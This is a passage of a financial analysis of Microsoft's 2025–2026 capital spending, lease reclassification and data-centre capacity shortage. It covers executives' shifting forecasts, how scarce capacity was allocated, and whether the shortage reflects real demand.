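More operating leases will make capex look smaller but, over time, make free cash flow look weaker. Rent on an operating lease reduces cash from operations, and so free cash flow, whereas most of the payments on a finance lease are recorded as debt repayments, which free cash flow excludes. Hood still expected free cash flow to be positive in FY27.

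Hood forecast capex of more than $50 billion for July to September 2026 under the new treatment, but it came to $45.2 billion. Herrera reported that she blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Cash payments more than doubled to $39.4 billion, but 格隆汇 noted that these too were below analysts' expectations, by 14.3%.

The $45.2 billion is 30% more than Microsoft spent in the same quarter of 2025, but the lease change makes the increase look too small. If the $15 billion Hood removed from the 2026 forecast falls evenly across the year's last two quarters, capex on the old basis would have been nearly $53 billion, up about 50%. This estimate is rough because the delays may have affected some of the same leases.

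The mix of spending is hard to compare with the year before for the same reason. About three quarters of the $45.2 billion went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, 陆 reported. A year earlier, the share was roughly half. Microsoft was buying more processors and paying more for memory and storage, but the share would have risen anyway because long leases on buildings dropped out of the total.

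In October 2026 Hood forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the next quarter and about $170 billion for calendar 2026. Microsoft had spent $118.1 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $52 billion for the last three months. Adding back the $15 billion of reclassified leases would bring the year's total to around $185 billion, about $5 billion below the April forecast. Capital spending for July to September was also about $5 billion below the forecast for that quarter.

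## Why Microsoft could not meet demand and how long the shortage lasted

Late deliveries matter because a data centre earns nothing until it has electricity and its servers are running. In July 2025 Microsoft had plenty of money but too few finished buildings with power to fill all its orders.

### From an empty site to a working server

Microsoft starts with land and a power supply, usually a connection to the local grid. Builders then put up the data centre and fit its electrical and cooling equipment. GPUs packed closely together produce more heat than fans can easily remove, so many newer data centres cool them with liquid. Once the building is ready, technicians install, connect and test the processors. Microsoft can then rent the servers to Azure customers or use them itself.

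The early steps in adding capacity take the longest. Microsoft (2026) told analysts in January that its new sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin were "multiyear deliveries". Processors have shorter lead times, Hood said that July. Extra spending can therefore bring in more GPUs fairly soon, but a site started today will not add to Azure revenue next quarter.

Microsoft can save time by leasing data centres that other companies have built or renting servers from specialist AI cloud companies, but it then depends on their builders and suppliers. From July to September 2026, some of this outside capacity arrived late. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with such companies. One AI cloud company, IREN, had moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised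 revenue into 2027.

### Whether the bottleneck changed

In October 2025 Hood told analysts on Microsoft's earnings call that for the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for GPUs and CPUs, not of the processors "per se".

The cause of the shortage is harder to identify in 2026. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from about half of capital spending in July to September 2025 to about two thirds in each of the next three quarters. This is consistent with Microsoft having more finished buildings to fill, but higher component prices also raised the share.

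On the April 2026 call, Karl Keirstead of UBS asked about physical limits on components. Hood said she felt "quite good" about working through them, and that much of the remaining work was getting processors and storage into place (Microsoft, 2026). Components had clearly become more of a problem than they were in October. But the late deliveries that autumn suggest Microsoft still didn't have all the ready-to-use capacity it wanted, so the shortage of space and power had probably eased but not ended.

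The shortage affected non-AI services as well as AI, since ordinary servers also need space and power. In October 2025 Hood said demand exceeded supply "across workloads", and when capacity arrived early in the March 2026 quarter, customers used more of both AI and non-AI services. Nadella said in July 2026 that CPUs matter as much as GPUs for running agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

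### The moving end date

Hood forecast several times when the shortage would ease. Each new date was later than the one before.

| Earnings call | Hood's forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supply and demand in better balance by June 2025 |
| April 2025 | AI capacity short beyond June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Short through December 2025 |
| October 2025 | Short through at least June 2026 |
| January 2026 | Demand still above supply, no date in her outlook |
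| April 2026 | Short through at least December 2026 |
| July 2026 | Demand still above supply, no date |

In the 15 months from January 2025 to April 2026, the forecast end of the shortage moved back by 18 months. Hood's wording also became more cautious. In January 2025 she expected an improvement by a specific month, but from October she gave only the earliest date the shortage might end.

On Microsoft's July 2025 call, Hood explained the first delays by saying that demand kept rising even though Microsoft was spending faster and trying to bring leases forward. Three months later she said, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not."

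Hood's explanation is plausible. In July 2025 she was looking only five months ahead, and any data centre that could open by December must already have been under construction. Microsoft should therefore have known roughly how much space it would have, while orders were harder to predict. But late construction could have produced the same result, and Hood did not say how much each contributed. The backlog and Azure's revenue both grew quickly afterwards, which supports her account.

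The shortage had not ended by late July 2026, more than a year after the date Hood first gave for its end. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that Azure again beat expectations in October despite delays at some outside providers.

### Who got the scarce capacity

Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft gave its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and security software, priority over Azure customers. It also set aside capacity for its researchers and product teams, and used some new equipment to replace servers that had reached the end of their lives. In January she described Azure as receiving the "remainder". This order had apparently not changed by the summer of 2026, when *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Copilot got chips before Azure customers.

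Nadella defended this on the January call, saying Microsoft did not want to "maximize just one business". He argued that a new Copilot customer deserves as much attention as a new Azure customer, because Copilot has its own profit margin and may keep that customer for years. He also counted computing capacity as part of research spending.

The policy cost Microsoft money because Azure customers mostly pay for what they use, whereas a Copilot subscriber on a flat fee can use more capacity without paying more. Microsoft said that growing use of GitHub Copilot had reduced profit margins in its Intelligent Cloud division. Margins improved during the June 2026 quarter, after Microsoft began charging GitHub Copilot customers by usage.

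Money spent replacing old servers adds less capacity than the same money spent on extra ones, because part of each new machine's capacity goes to the old one's work. Replacement can still help where electricity is the limit, since newer processors usually do more computing with the same power.

In October 2025 Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked Hood how much revenue the shortage had cost Azure and whether customers might take their work elsewhere. She said the lost revenue was hard to quantify, but that Azure probably bore most of it and "the number could be higher". On the question about customers, she said only that Microsoft had worked hard to limit the effect. Foley wrote that it wasn't clear how much the shortage would affect current and future Azure customers (*Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*, 2025).

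Hood came closer to an estimate in January 2026. If Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025, she said, Azure's growth rate "would have been over 40". The reported rate for October to December was 39%, or 38% in constant currency. Azure's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was about $17.3 billion, so each extra percentage point of growth was worth about $170 million:

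From 39% to 40%: about $170 million

From 38% to 40%: about $350 million

These are minimums, equal to roughly 1% of Azure's $24.1 billion revenue that quarter. Hood did not say how far above 40% the rate would have gone. Her example covers only new GPUs, so it leaves out CPUs, older GPUs and any customers Microsoft could not have served even with all the new GPUs. It also does not count what Copilot and the research teams would have lost.

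### How much capacity Microsoft added

Data centre companies often measure capacity in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nadella said in July 2025 that Microsoft had added more than two gigawatts in the previous 12 months.

Microsoft then roughly doubled its pace, adding nearly one gigawatt of capacity from October to December 2025 and about one more in each of the next two quarters. It opened 88 data centres in fiscal year 2026, 31 of them in the last quarter. The Wisconsin site, called Fairwater, began operating in April 2026, six weeks ahead of schedule. Microsoft plans to expand it to two gigawatts, about as much as the company added worldwide in the year to July 2025.

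In October 2025, Nadella said that AI capacity would rise by more than 80% in FY26 and that Microsoft's total data centre footprint would roughly double in two years. In July 2026, he said the doubling was on track but did not say whether Microsoft had met the 80% target.

Doubling in two years means growing by about 41% a year. Azure grew by between 38% and 43% in constant currency during FY26. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the same data centres also run Copilot and other products, but it is what one would expect if supply was limiting Azure's growth.

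Microsoft also got new equipment working sooner. In its largest regions, "dock-to-live" time, from a GPU's arrival at the loading dock to its first use, fell by nearly 20% between January and April 2026 and by nearly 50% over FY26. If installation had taken ten weeks, halving it would let Microsoft start earning revenue from each delivery five weeks earlier. That brings revenue forward without adding processors, so Microsoft cannot keep repeating the gain.

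Better software let Microsoft do more with the GPUs it already had. The 90% increase in tokens per GPU for the GPT-4o models, which Nadella reported in July 2025, means that the same number of tokens needed only about 53% as many GPUs as a year earlier. Later calls brought more such figures:

| Period | Models or products | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | over 30% per GPU |
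| October–December 2025 | OpenAI models behind Microsoft's Copilots | 50% |
| January–March 2026 | Most-used models across Copilot | 40% |
| Start of the year to July 2026 | Copilot workloads | fourfold |

Multiplying these figures together would be a mistake because they cover different models and overlapping periods, and because Microsoft chose heavily used examples, where engineers have the most reason to improve efficiency. Producing tokens more efficiently also does little for a customer who wants to train a model or run a database.

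These improvements did not end the shortage, because customers quickly bought the capacity they freed. Microsoft told analysts in July 2026 that efficiency gains turned into revenue within the same quarter. Cheaper tokens may also have encouraged people to use more of them.

### Whether the shortage proves strong demand

When customers want more than Microsoft can supply, Azure's growth depends on how much capacity arrives, how early in the quarter it arrives and how much of it Azure gets. Hood's explanations for beating her forecasts fit this pattern. She said efficiency gains let Microsoft move some capacity to Azure in the December 2025 quarter, and that new capacity was ready earlier than planned in the March quarter. For the June quarter, she credited greater efficiency and earlier delivery, along with GitHub Copilot's new pricing.

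Azure's growth rate therefore doesn't show how fast demand grew, whether the rate rose from 39% to 43% or stayed flat. Investors who sold after the January 2026 results may have overlooked this, since Microsoft could have reported growth above 40% by giving its own products and researchers fewer GPUs.

Even so, the speed at which Microsoft sold extra capacity is good evidence that the shortage was real. Microsoft roughly doubled the rate at which it added capacity, and Azure's revenue growth still rose. If demand had been only slightly above supply, the first few additions would have met it and later ones would have gone partly unused. This shows that customers were waiting at each step, but not how many were still waiting afterwards.

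It is also unclear what Microsoft counts as demand. Some of it came from inside the company, where research teams can nearly always use more GPUs and don't pay a market price for them. Nadella had also turned down customers whose needs were too concentrated in one place or one type of computing. He said Microsoft could have served some of them but did not think it was in its long-term interest. Customers who fear a shortage may also ask for more than they need, or approach several suppliers at once.

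A lasting shortage is also partly a choice to keep prices lower, because a company with too many customers can raise prices until some of them leave. Hood said in July 2026 that newer contracts could reflect higher component costs, but that prices had to work for customers over the long term. CRN reported that by October Nadella was willing to take large orders only "as long as the pricing is right".

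Hood gave no figure for the orders Microsoft could not fill, and outsiders cannot count them. Microsoft has a reason to stress the shortage, because it helps justify record spending. But admitting to a shortage also gives customers a reason to try Amazon or Google, and executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits, so Microsoft probably did not invent it.

In July 2026, Hood pointed to evidence from outside Microsoft, namely prices in the spot market, where buyers get computing equipment or capacity for immediate use instead of under a long contract. Other companies set those prices too, so investors can check them. High spot prices would show that capacity was scarce across the industry, and a sustained fall would be an early sign that the shortage was easing.

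Higher memory prices raised the cost of Microsoft's data centres and made PCs more expensive. In July to September 2026 Microsoft's revenue from devices and Windows licences sold to PC makers fell 22%, which Nadella blamed on higher memory and storage costs, Wheatley reported. These price rises also suggest that orders for components were outrunning production. But prices would rise in the same way if every large cloud company was overestimating future demand for AI, because chipmakers would receive the same orders.
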